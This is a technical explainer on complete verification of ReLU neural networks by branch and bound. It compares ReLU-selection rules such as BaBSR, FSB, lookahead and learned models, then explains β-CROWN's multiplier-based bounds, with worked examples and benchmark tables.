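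Some problems are hard however the verifier splits them. Bunel and colleagues trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones and varied one quantity at a time: the number of inputs from 5 to 784, the width of the layers from 10 to 100, the number of layers from 2 to 7, and the margin by which the property is true or false. Nearly all methods slowed down similarly with more inputs, wider layers and margins closer to zero. In the first version of this test, no method settled more than half of the 27 properties.

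### What the running times depend on

The comparisons with older tools also reflect differences in software. Reluplex and Planet are C++ programs that use the free linear-programming solver GLPK. The new variants are Python programs that use Gurobi, a commercial solver that may be faster. Some of BaBSB's lead over Reluplex may therefore come from Gurobi. The comparison among BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB avoids this problem because all three use the same code and solver.

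The balance between tightness and speed in computing bounds also depends on hardware. All these runs used a single core of a desktop processor and solved their linear programs one after another. Bunel and colleagues identified linear programs as the main bottleneck and suggested using graphics processors to compute tight intermediate bounds quickly. Current verifiers rely on such hardware. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still uses a branching score that generalises BaBSR, but the running times from these experiments are far out of date. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN proved a series of ACAS Xu properties in about 1.5 seconds each, less than BaBSB's average time for a single subproblem.

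## Choosing the next ReLU: from gradient scores to lookahead

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a verifier can compare all its input splits with little computation. An image classifier can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, and the order in which the verifier splits them greatly affects the running time. A split that improves neither bound doubles the work, because the verifier must solve much the same problem twice. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, point out that the two new subproblems usually resemble their parent, so a rule that made a bad choice for the parent is likely to make another in both.

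### Strong branching

Strong branching, a rule from integer programming, tries out every option. It computes a lower bound for both children of each candidate split, then makes the split with the best pair of bounds. The running example has two candidates:

| Split | Bound if active | Bound if inactive |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU, with input x1 + x2 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Second ReLU, with input x1 − x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

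Splitting the second ReLU finishes the proof, while splitting the first leaves one child open. Whether strong branching finds the better split depends on how it combines the two children's bounds into one score. BaBSB's criterion for input splits uses the worse child's bound, which is −0.25 for the first ReLU and 0.25 for the second, so it selects the second. Summing the bounds would select the first ReLU, with a score of 1 against 0.5. The sum is misleading because it rewards a bound of 1.25 over one of 0.25, although either is enough to prune the subproblem.

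Lu and Kumar avoid this problem by counting every positive bound as 0. If L is the parent's bound and L1 and L2 are the children's bounds, they measure the improvement as

m = (min(L1, 0) + min(L2, 0) − 2L) / (−2L).

This is 0 if the split changes nothing and 1 if the verifier can prune both children. In the example, m is 0.5 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second.

De Palma and colleagues call full strong branching impractical for neural networks. On the larger digit classifier in the 2020 experiments, each linear program took more than two seconds. With 500 unstable ReLUs, a single decision would require 1,000 linear programs, or more than half an hour. Even in the running example, strong branching saves no computation overall. It computes five bounds, one for the original problem and four for the possible children, and splitting the first ReLU and then the second also takes five. Practical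 rules are therefore designed to make nearly the same choice with much less computation.

### Gradient scores and BaBSR

Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, ranks unstable ReLUs by gradient scores, which reflect how strongly each one affects the network's output. In the running example, the slope of f is −1 with respect to the first ReLU's output and −0.5 with respect to the second's, so a score based only on the size of the slope picks the first. Such a score can favor a ReLU that strongly affects the output but has little relaxation error, the same weakness that Rubies-Royo and colleagues found in ReluVal's score for inputs. For example, if a ReLU has l = −0.01 and u = 10, its chord is never more than 0.01 above the true output, so splitting it gains very little unless the slope is very large.

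BaBSR's score takes both influence and error into account. Bunel and colleagues derive it from the quick bound, whose lines above and below an unstable ReLU both have the slope of the chord. For a ReLU with input z and output h, the score uses four quantities:

- s = u/(u − l) is the slope of the chord.
- c = −l·u/(u − l) is the height of the chord at z = 0, where the gap between chord and ReLU is largest.
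- b is the bias, the constant that the network adds to form z.
- λ is the ReLU's weight in the bound with its sign reversed. When the backward calculation reaches this ReLU, the lower bound on f contains the term −λ·h.

If λ is positive, the quick bound replaces h by the chord, s·z + c. If λ is negative, it uses the line s·z instead. Either way, the ReLU adds −s·λ·b − c·max(0, λ) to the constant part of the bound. Once a split fixes the phase, this contribution becomes 0 in the inactive phase and −λ·b in the active phase. The constant part therefore rises by

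s·λ·b + c·max(0, λ) in the inactive phase, and
(s − 1)·λ·b + c·max(0, λ) in the active phase.

BaBSR takes the smaller of the two and ignores its sign:

score = | min(s·λ·b, (s − 1)·λ·b) + c·max(0, λ) |.

The term c·max(0, λ) is the chord's error at z = 0 multiplied by the ReLU's weight. It is zero when λ is negative, because the bound then doesn't use the chord. The terms with b account for the bias. An unstable ReLU passes on the fraction s of it, an active one passes on all of it, and an inactive one passes on none. The running example has no biases and c = 1 for both ReLUs, so the scores are the weights, 1 and 0.5.

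Bounding both children of every ReLU, even with the quick bound, would take up to two backward passes per ReLU. BaBSR needs only one pass in total because its score ignores how changing one ReLU's slope also changes the weights of everything before it, down to the inputs. Bunel and colleagues justify this omission by observing that, on their data sets, the terms at the ReLU itself usually dominate when the weights within each layer are of similar size.

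They don't dominate in the running example. The score predicts that splitting the first ReLU raises the bound by 1 in both phases, but the bound doesn't change in the active phase and rises by 1.5 in the inactive phase. The relaxed minimum lies at (1, 1), where the first ReLU has input 2 and its chord is already exact, so making it active changes nothing there. For the second ReLU, the prediction of 0.5 in both phases is correct. BaBSR therefore splits the first ReLU, prunes the inactive child and has to split the second ReLU in the active child. The proof takes five bound computations, whereas splitting the second ReLU first would take three.

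Bunel and colleagues also added a rule for large convolutional layers in which each ReLU depends on only a few units. Splitting these ReLUs often improved the global lower bound very little, so BaBSR skips these layers until all the other scores are small. It then treats the scores as unreliable and can choose a ReLU at random, preferring those in other layers. De Palma and colleagues describe a version that instead falls back on c·max(0, λ) alone.

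BaBSR did much better than Neurify on images in the 2020 experiments, but the two tools also compute their bounds differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of the score.

### FSB: bounding the children of a shortlist

De Palma and colleagues wanted choices closer to those of strong branching. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses scores only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Compute a modified BaBSR score and the fallback score c·max(0, λ) for every unstable ReLU.
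2. In each layer, shortlist the ReLU with the highest value of each score.
3. For each ReLU on the shortlist, compute a fast lower bound for both children. This is the better of the quick bound and CROWN's.
4. Split the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

With three hidden layers, the shortlist has at most six ReLUs and needs at most twelve fast bounds, however wide the layers are. De Palma and colleagues' verifier makes many passes through the network to bound each subproblem, so the time spent choosing splits was negligible by comparison in their experiments.

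The modified score in step 1 uses the larger of BaBSR's two estimated rises instead of the smaller, so a high score requires a large rise in only one phase. This conflicts with De Palma and colleagues' stated aim of favouring splits that improve both children. For a ReLU with l = −1, u = 3, b = 1 and λ = 1, the estimated rises are 1.5 in the inactive phase and 0.5 in the active phase, so BaBSR's score is 0.5 and the modified score is 1.5. The comparison in step 4 does favour balanced splits, because it ranks splits by their worse child.

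The tests used three classifiers of small colour photographs, with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour. All rules ran with the same bounding method, so the differences come from the choice of splits. Each cell gives the average time (counting a timeout as one hour), the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts:

| Rule | Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Deep, 6,756 ReLUs |
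|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s; 146,700; 20% | 524 s; 67,496; 11% | 234 s; 15,443; 4% |
| Modified score alone | 704 s; 125,989; 17% | 300 s; 38,477; 6% | 256 s; 13,573; 4% |
| FSB | 546 s; 85,434; 12% | 247 s; 20,324; 6% | 32 s; 1,702; 0% |

FSB cut the average time by a third on the Base network and by a factor of seven on the Deep one. The modified score also helped on its own, despite the doubtful explanation. On the Deep network, however, the modified score reduced the number of subproblems but increased the time, because it tended to lead to splits in early layers, after which the verifier has to recompute the intermediate bounds of all later layers.

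The choice of properties may exaggerate FSB's lead. Lu and Kumar built this data set by adjusting the size of each input region until the property was suitably hard for BaBSR. The data set therefore leaves out properties that BaBSR proves quickly, and it may also leave out some that are hard only for another rule.

FSB still misses the best split if its shortlist leaves it out. In the running example, both scores rank the first ReLU highest in the only hidden layer, so FSB bounds the children of that ReLU alone and makes the same choice as BaBSR. With a shortlist of two, it would have found the better split. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the default rule in α,β-CROWN is k-FSB, which uses a small number k of candidates and gives up a little quality for much less computation per split. They also describe a variant for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, that estimates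 the improvement from linear bounds running directly from the candidate to the input.

### Lookahead: simulating two levels of splits

FSB judges a split by its immediate effect, but some splits pay off only after a further one. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the simulation to two levels:

1. Shortlist some unstable ReLUs with a score that needs little computation.
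2. Split each of them in turn and update the bounds in both phases.
3. In each phase, let the verifier's usual rule choose another ReLU, split it and update the bounds again.
4. Score the resulting subproblems, combine the scores into one number and restore the verifier's original state.
5. Make the split with the best number.

FSB is the special case with one level of simulation at every decision. Simulating two levels requires up to six bound updates per candidate instead of two. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only at the top of the search tree, where a choice affects every subproblem below it, and then return to the usual rule.

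They built lookahead into two verifiers, with different scores. In Marabou, the shortlist consists of the ten ReLUs whose input range is most evenly balanced around zero. A split that fixes the phases of p other ReLUs in one child and q in the other gets the score

p·q / (p + q + 1).

A split that fixes nine ReLUs in one child and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores 2.3, although both fix ten in total. To look two levels ahead, the program applies the formula first to the lower level and then to the results. α,β-CROWN uses BaBSR's scores to shortlist 15 ReLUs. Its own score for each candidate combines the width of the bounds, their distance from zero and an estimate of the influence on f. The program then adds half of a balanced combination of the scores one level further down to the candidate's immediate score.

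Counting fixed phases does not separate the two candidates in the running example, because fixing either ReLU leaves the other unstable. Like the sum of triangle areas in the shadow-price method for input splits, a count also does not measure how much each ReLU affects f.

#### Results in two verifiers

In Marabou, lookahead made the largest difference on NAP, a benchmark in which patterns of active and inactive neurons define the input region. With a 30-minute limit, BaBSR solved 30 of 235 problems. Adding lookahead raised this to 47, an increase of 57%, but left four-fifths of the benchmark unsolved. The gain depended on the settings, with other versions of lookahead solving between 36 and 47 problems.

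Elsewhere the effect was smaller. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, BaBSR solved 80 of 120 problems with or without lookahead. On four classifiers of handwritten digits, lookahead raised the number of problems solved from 1,082 to 1,101 of 2,000.

Lookahead's extra computation is worthwhile only on hard problems. Davis and colleagues report an easy NAP problem on which using lookahead raised the total time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, with lookahead itself taking 87.5% of the new total. They also report a hard NN4Sys problem on which lookahead took seven seconds but reduced the total from 538 seconds to 66. A verifier could avoid much of the loss on easy problems by starting with a simple rule and using lookahead only if the problem is still unsolved after a few seconds, but it would have to restart the search to change the first splits.

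In α,β-CROWN, lookahead replaced FSB for the first five rounds of splitting. Davis and colleagues report average speedups of 15% to 24% on six image classifiers, for true properties that required branch and bound, though the average times they list for the same runs fell by 8% to 22%. Lookahead solved 413 of these problems and FSB 411, so it mostly sped up proofs that the verifier would also have found with FSB. Using lookahead for only the first round gave times within about 8% of those for five rounds, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the first split.

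#### Phase-fixing lemmas

The simulated splits also yield information that remains valid if the verifier splits a different ReLU. Suppose it simulates splitting ReLU r and bounds the input of another ReLU in each phase. Every input of the subproblem puts r in one phase or the other, so the smaller of the two lower bounds holds for the whole subproblem. If it is at least 0, the other ReLU is always active. Likewise, the larger of the two upper bounds holds, and if it is at most 0, the other ReLU is always inactive. Davis and colleagues call such facts lemmas.

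For an example, take a ReLU in the second layer with input

y = 0.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2),

where the two terms come from separate neurons in the first layer. The triangle relaxation gives y ≥ −0.5, so this ReLU appears unstable. If the verifier fixes either phase of one first-layer neuron and recomputes the bounds of its twin, it finds y = 0.5. Both phases give the same answer, so the second-layer ReLU is always active, and the verifier never needs to split it.

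In Marabou, these lemmas did not change the number of NAP problems solved, but they cut the average time on NN4Sys from 148 to 115 seconds. Davis and colleagues left them out of α,β-CROWN. Their theorem that the combined bound is never looser than the old one can fail with CROWN, which chooses the line below a ReLU based on l and u. For l = −2 and u = 1.9, CROWN uses h ≥ 0. If a split tightens l to −1.5, then u exceeds −l and CROWN switches to h ≥ z. The lower bound on the ReLU's output then falls from 0 to −1.5, even though its input range has narrowed.

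Phase fixing can be sound in α,β-CROWN, although Davis and colleagues conclude otherwise. A looser bound is still valid, and the verifier can keep the tighter of the old and new bounds. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) later prove that the combined bound is sound whenever the bounds in both phases are, and they derive lemmas in α,β-CROWN.

Davis and Wu simulate splits to find how the phases of ReLUs constrain one another, rather than to choose the next split. Their program fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase, updates the bounds with a limited amount of computation and records the phases this forces on other ReLUs. If fixing a phase leads to a contradiction, that ReLU must be in the opposite phase. The program passes these facts to a SAT solver, which can reject a combination of splits without computing a new bound. They report that the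 technique helps both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, with up to 34% more properties proved.

### Scores taken where the proof fails

BaBSR picks the wrong ReLU in the running example because its score ignores where the relaxed minimum lies. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) define a score that uses this location. When linear bound propagation fails to prove a property, it still produces a linear lower bound on f, and it is easy to find the corner x* of the box that minimises this bound. If f(x*) is positive, x* is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network. The score of a ReLU is the size of its weight in the bound times the gap between the chord and the true ReLU at x*.

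In the running example, x* = (1, 1). The first ReLU has input 2, where the chord is exact, so its score is 0. The second has input 0, where the chord is 1 too high, so its score is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The verifier chooses the second ReLU without first computing bounds for the children, and splitting it finishes the proof.

The score counts only ReLUs whose output has a negative weight in the bound, because the bound uses the chord for these. The chord depends only on l and u, so the verifier has to split to change it. For a positive weight, the bound uses the line h ≥ αz, and α,β-CROWN can reduce the error there by adjusting α. When the score included both kinds of error, the average number of branches on the Base network rose from 578 to 43,855 for problems that both versions solved.

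Li and colleagues tested the score inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the average number of branches and the average time:

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| Photographs, Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
| Photographs, Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| Handwritten digits | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

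The new score, which uses where the proof fails, clearly beat BaBSR on the Deep and Base networks. On the Wide network it needed no more branches than BaBSR for 83% of the problems, but a few very long runs made its average worse. FSB, which bounds the children, still had the fewest branches on every network and the shortest average time on three of the four.

The same experiments provide some evidence against gradient scores. When Li and colleagues replaced the weights from the linear bound with the gradient of the real network at x*, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. The gradient ignores any ReLU that is inactive at x*, even if its chord contributes a large error there. In the running example, the second ReLU has input 0, which is exactly on the boundary between active and inactive.

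Marabou's rule, pseudo-impact, also uses the errors of a relaxed solution, but it relies on the history of the run. Marabou tracks the sum of infeasibilities, the total amount by which its current solution violates the ReLU equations. It estimates how much each ReLU affects this sum and splits the one with the largest estimate. VeriNet's rule, DeepSplit, estimates how much a split would tighten the relaxations of later ReLUs, an indirect effect that BaBSR's score leaves out. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* lists DeepSplit and FSB as strategies for selecting ReLUs.

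No simple rule is best on every network. In Davis and colleagues' experiments with Marabou, pseudo-impact without lookahead solved 405 of 500 problems on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 ReLUs, and BaBSR solved 370. On a narrower but deeper classifier, with twenty layers of 20 ReLUs, BaBSR solved 183 problems and pseudo-impact solved 130.

### Learning which ReLU to split

These differences are one argument for learning the rule from data, since it is hard to know in advance which score suits a given network, and the best score may change during a run. A trained model can also use more information than a short formula, and it needs far less computation than strong branching.

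#### Imitating strong branching

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network, a model that computes a vector for each node of a graph from the vectors of its neighbours. The graph here is the network being verified, with the inputs, ReLUs and output as nodes and the weights on the edges. Each ReLU starts with features such as its intermediate bounds, its bias and its values in the solution of the relaxation. The model passes information forwards and backwards through the layers several times, then turns each ReLU's vector into a branching score. Nodes of the same kind share parameters, so the model can be applied to networks of different sizes.

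The training examples come from strong branching, with the measure m as the target. The model learns to rank good splits above poor ones but need not order splits of similar quality. To limit the computation, Lu and Kumar bounded the children of only those ReLUs with high BaBSR scores and a random sample covering at least 5% of each layer. They started from 565 images and ran the complete search with strong branching on only a quarter of the properties that BaBSR had solved in time. For the rest, they made up to ten splits with a simpler rule before using strong branching for a single decision, and repeated this to collect about 20 examples per property.

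A trained model can fail without warning, so the verifier checks each decision. If the bounds improve by less than a set threshold, it uses a hand-written rule for that split. One version also adjusts the model during the run whenever this happens.

On the network used for training, the model needed about half as much time and half as many branches as BaBSR. For the hardest group of properties, the average time fell from 3,128 to 1,577 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out fell from 41% to 22%. Adjusting the model during the run lowered these to 1,369 seconds and 18%.

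The model also transferred to larger networks without retraining. The average time fell from 4,137 to 2,368 seconds on a wider network and from 4,016 to 2,308 seconds on a deeper one. But the model was not reliably better on every property. It timed out on 12.7% of the properties of the wider network and 4.8% of those of the deeper one. The test sets contained only properties that BaBSR had solved within the same two-hour limit, so the results don't show whether the model can solve properties on which BaBSR times out.

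The model is also tied to the verifier's bounding method, because its features and its training targets depend on the bounds. De Palma and colleagues had to retrain it for their own verifier before they could compare it with FSB. They left out the adjustment during the run, which they considered a modest improvement. FSB needed fewer subproblems on all three networks:

| Network | Learned model | FSB |
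|---|---|---|
| Base | 92,904; 634 s | 85,434; 546 s |
| Wide | 25,337; 275 s | 20,324; 247 s |
| Deep | 3,959; 88 s | 1,702; 32 s |

This is the strongest evidence against learned branching on these problems. The model learns to imitate strong branching from past examples, while FSB needs no training and carries out a small part of strong branching on the actual subproblem.

#### Learning from the size of the search tree

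Strong branching is itself only a guide, since the split with the best immediate bounds does not always lead to the smallest tree. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, train a model on the outcome of the search instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones lead to high rewards. For each split, the program receives a penalty once the search below that split is complete:

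penalty = (splits actually made below) / (2^k − 1),

where k is the number of ReLUs that were still undecided. The denominator is the number of splits in a complete tree. If k = 10 and the search needs 31 splits, the penalty is about 0.03.

The formula makes splits at different depths comparable, but it gives little information about splits near the top of a large tree. With 100 undecided ReLUs, even a million splits give a penalty of only about 10^−24. This may be one reason Swisa and Katz got no improvement when they trained the program from scratch. Instead, they first trained it to imitate existing rules such as BaBSR for 5,000 splits, then let it learn from 40,000 splits of its own. In all their tests, pseudo-impact made the first three splits, so the learned rule was never used at the very top of the tree.

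They tested the program in Marabou on ACAS Xu, with a one-hour limit. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the problems. On the remaining 170 problems from the first four properties, the learned rule solved 147, compared with 145 for BaBSR, 143 for a rule that prefers balanced input ranges, and 107 for pseudo-impact. Its average time was 693 seconds, compared with 771 for the best fixed rule. On 2,970 robustness problems for a single network, the learned rule solved 2,848 and the best fixed rule solved 2,826, with average times of 328 and 349 seconds.

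Whether such gains justify the training depends on the number of problems. On the first set, the learned rule saved about 79 seconds per problem, so it takes roughly 90 problems to make up for two hours of training. On the robustness set, it saved about 21 seconds per problem, so it takes around 350. Training therefore saves no time for someone who wants to check one property of a new network, but it may well save time for a developer who verifies the same network thousands of times.

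The main open question for this approach is whether a trained model works beyond the problems it was trained on. Swisa and Katz trained a separate model for each of the two sets, even though both concern ACAS Xu, and left transfer between different networks to future work. Lu and Kumar showed some transfer with their graph network, but only between image classifiers trained similarly and verified with the same bounding method.

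Davis and colleagues suggest using a learned model to shortlist ReLUs for lookahead. The verifier would then bound the children of each candidate before splitting, so a wrong score from the model would waste some computation but would not by itself commit the search to a bad split.

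## β-CROWN: fast bounds that respect the splits

How much a split helps depends on which ReLU the verifier chooses and on how much of the split's information the bounding method can use. Linear bound propagation is much faster than solving a linear program, but it ignores some of the information that the linear program would use. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing information to bound propagation with little extra computation. The verifier α,β-CROWN takes the second half of its name from this method.

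### What a split adds to the relaxation

Suppose that a verifier splits a ReLU with input z and output h and takes the inactive phase. This can tighten the relaxation in three ways:

- The ReLU becomes exactly linear. Its triangle shrinks to the line h = 0, so it no longer adds any error.
- Its sign becomes a constraint, z ≤ 0. In the first hidden layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the constraint cuts off part of the input box. In a deeper layer, it restricts the outputs of earlier layers.
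- The intermediate bounds of other ReLUs can shrink, because the subproblem contains fewer inputs.

The active phase works the same way, with h = z and z ≥ 0.

In the running example only the first effect matters. Splitting the second ReLU raises the bound to 0.25 in both phases simply by making that ReLU linear. To see the other two effects, replace the second unit by ReLU(2x1 + x2) and take the branch in which the first ReLU is inactive, so that x1 + x2 ≤ 0. On the whole box, the input of the new unit lies between −3 and 3, so its chord is

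h ≤ (2x1 + x2 + 3)/2 = 1.5 + x1 + 0.5·x2.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 3, but this point lies outside the branch because x1 + x2 is 2 there. On the branch, the chord reaches at most 2, at (1, −1). The constraint also lowers the upper bound u on the unit's input from 3 to 1, since 2x1 + x2 is at most 1 on the branch. The chord then becomes h ≤ (2x1 + x2 + 3)/4, and the upper bound on the output falls to 1, the true maximum.

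On this branch f = 2.25 − 0.5·h, so the upper bounds 3, 2 and 1 on h give lower bounds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 on f, all of them positive. If the constant were 1.25, the first lower bound would be −0.25, and a verifier using it would have to split again.

Plain linear bound propagation gives the bound of 3. It replaces the split ReLU with its exact linear form, but its last step sets each input separately to its lower or upper limit. This is correct for a box, where the inputs vary independently. Under the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the values allowed for one input depend on the other, and no step of the calculation accounts for this.

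### Optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete* nevertheless made linear bound propagation the main bounding method of a complete verifier, because a graphics processor (GPU) can compute such bounds for hundreds of subproblems at once. To make the bounds tight enough, it first replaced CROWN's fixed rule for choosing the slope α of each lower line h ≥ αz with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. For ReLU(x1 + x2) alone, gradient ascent lowers α from 1 to 0, which raises the bound from CROWN's −2 to the exact value, 0.

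The slopes also affect the intermediate bounds of later layers. Suppose a unit in the second layer has the input ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5. The input's upper bound is 1.5, and its lower bound is −2.5 with α = 1 and −0.5 with α = 0. The largest gap between the unit and its chord is therefore 0.94 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. A linear program cannot make this improvement, because its intermediate bounds must be fixed numbers; treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Optimised bound propagation can therefore produce a tighter final bound than a linear program that starts from the same intermediate bounds.

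Wang and colleagues measured this effect without splitting, on 200 images and a classifier of handwritten digits. CROWN proved robustness for 1% of the images. A linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds proved 3.5% in 22 seconds per image. Bound propagation with optimised slopes proved 14% in 2.7 seconds. A linear program with the optimised intermediate bounds also proved 14%, but took 40 seconds.

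### Phase combinations that no input produces

After a split, *Fast and Complete* only sets l or u of the split ReLU to zero. Better slopes don't make up for the missing constraint, as a one-input version of the TwinStream example shows:

f(x) = m + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1 and a small positive m.

Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems. If both neurons are in the same phase, f equals m and the bound is exact. If the first is inactive and the second active, f becomes m − x; with the phases exchanged, it becomes m + x. These two mixed-phase subproblems contain only the boundary point x = 0, but bound propagation minimises over the whole interval and gets m − 1 in both. This bound is still negative and no ReLU is left to split, so the search can't continue.

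*Fast and Complete* uses this network, with m = 0 and the property f ≥ 0, to prove that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete. It also proves that the method becomes complete if a linear program checks just those subproblems in which every unstable ReLU has a fixed phase. The implementation starts using linear programs earlier, once it has 12,000 open subproblems. Until then, splitting an impossible subproblem wastes work because it creates two more impossible ones. If a linear program eliminates a subproblem, the implementation also tries its parent, since pruning the parent removes everything below it.

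### A multiplier for every split

β-CROWN moves each constraint into the function that the verifier minimises. For an inactive split, z ≤ 0, choose any number β ≥ 0. On every input of the subproblem, β·z is zero or negative. Hence

minimum of f over the subproblem
≥ minimum of f + β·z over the subproblem
≥ minimum of f + β·z over the whole box.

The first step holds because adding a number that is never positive cannot raise f. The second holds because the box contains the subproblem. The last line no longer has the split constraint, so bound propagation can handle it. The same argument covers an active split, z ≥ 0, with −β·z as the added term. This argument is called weak duality, and β is a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a penalty on inputs that violate the constraint. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never unsound.

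For the upper bound in the variant example, the signs are reversed. On the branch −β·(x1 + x2) is at least 0, so adding it to the chord keeps the upper bound valid:

h ≤ 1.5 + x1 + 0.5·x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = 1.5 + (1 − β)·x1 + (0.5 − β)·x2.

The largest value of the right-hand side on the box is 1.5 + |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|:

| β | Function to maximise | Upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 + x1 + 0.5·x2 | 3 |
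| 0.25 | 1.5 + 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5·x1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 0.5·x2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 − x1 − 1.5·x2 | 4 |

With β = 0, the method is the same as CROWN. Raising β improves the bound until it reaches 2 at β = 0.5. The bound stays at 2 up to β = 1 and then gets worse. At β = 2, it is still valid but looser than if the verifier had ignored the split.

In a deeper network, β-CROWN adds one operation to the backward calculation. Replacing a layer's ReLUs by lines gives a bound on f that is a weighted sum of their inputs z. β-CROWN then adds β to the weight of every z with an inactive split and subtracts β from the weight of every z with an active split, using a separate β for each, before continuing to the previous layer. The result is a linear function of the network's inputs, which β-CROWN minimises over the box as CROWN does. Standard software for training neural networks computes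 the gradient of this minimum with respect to all α and β. After each ascent step, the program resets any negative β to 0 and any α outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps per bound.

They also prove that, if the intermediate bounds are fixed and α and β have their best values, the bound equals the minimum of the linear program with all triangles and all split constraints. This holds because every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimum, and α and β are the dual's variables in another form. Each β belongs to one split constraint, while α describes how the dual divides its weight between the two lower sides of a triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. In the variant's linear program, maximising the chord subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 0 gives 2, the same as β-CROWN. Twenty steps may not reach the optimum, so in practice the bound can be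 somewhat looser.

The multipliers also resolve impossible phase combinations. In the network with two identical ReLUs, f = m − x in the subproblem where the first is inactive. Adding β·x with β = 1 gives m, so the verifier can prune the subproblem.

If the constraints have no common solution, the bound can grow without limit. Suppose one split requires x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and another requires x ≥ 0. With the same β for both, the added terms are β·(x + 0.5) − β·x = 0.5·β for every x. A large enough β makes the bound positive, and the verifier discards the subproblem like any other. If the ascent stops before the bound becomes positive, the verifier does some unnecessary splitting. β-CROWN can therefore be complete without a linear-programming solver.

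### Intermediate bounds inside a subproblem

The best bound in the variant, 1, requires lowering u from 3 to 1. A multiplier β′ can also do this, because the largest value of 2x1 + x2 − β′·(x1 + x2) on the box is |2 − β′| + |1 − β′|, which equals 1 for any β′ between 1 and 2. With the new chord, the final bound of 1 requires a β between 0.25 and 0.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the two calculations need different multipliers. Using a single value for both would give a bound of about 1.4 at best.

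In a network with L layers of d neurons, separate α and β for every intermediate bound would require on the order of L²d² variables. Wang and colleagues let the neurons of a layer share them, which reduces the number to about L²d. *Fast and Complete* uses the same slopes for all bounds, so it has only about Ld variables.

β-CROWN, as Wang and colleagues ran it, would stop at 2 in the variant for two reasons. Their formula for an intermediate bound includes only splits in earlier layers, and here both ReLUs are in the first layer. More importantly, they found that recomputing intermediate bounds in every subproblem took too long on most of their networks, so they optimised these bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards changed only those of the split ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues made a similar choice. Both groups accepted looser triangles in return for many more subproblems per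 second. The opposite choice worked on ACAS Xu, where BaBSB spent more than a second per subproblem on tight intermediate bounds. On small fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues also gave a mixed-integer solver up to 80% of the time budget to tighten some of these bounds before branching began.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) tightens intermediate bounds inside each subproblem with much less computation. It keeps each neuron's linear bounds from the first propagation and optimises them over the part of the box that satisfies the splits. For a single constraint, this is the one-multiplier calculation above, and it does not need gradient ascent. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where an input's weight becomes zero, so sorting the breakpoints and checking the slope on either side gives the exact optimum. For 2x1 + x2 in the variant, the breakpoints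 are 1 and 2, and the method would find u = 1. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

A faster version first shrinks the input box as far as the constraints allow, then evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. This would not help in the variant, because the region x1 + x2 ≤ 0 still touches all four sides of the box. Zhou and colleagues report that, on a network with three hidden layers, a full new propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds. Their techniques reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks.

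### The 2021 comparison on colour photographs

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the Base, Wide and Deep classifiers, with the same 100 properties per network and one-hour limit as the FSB tests. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, and each property requires that the classifier never scores one particular wrong class above the correct one. The table covers a selection of the methods, and each cell gives the average time, average number of branches and share of timeouts.

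The De Palma verifier solves the triangle relaxation layer by layer on a GPU, with multipliers that make neighbouring layers agree. The active-set verifier uses a tighter relaxation. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) describes its approach.

| Bounds | Choice of ReLU | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
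| Linear programs | learned model | 1,795 s; 565; 33% | 1,367 s; 373; 15% | 1,055 s; 132; 4% |
| *Fast and Complete* | BaBSR | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| Active sets | BaBSR | 382 s; 12,005; 7% | 166 s; 2,233; 3% | 190 s; 2,492; 2% |
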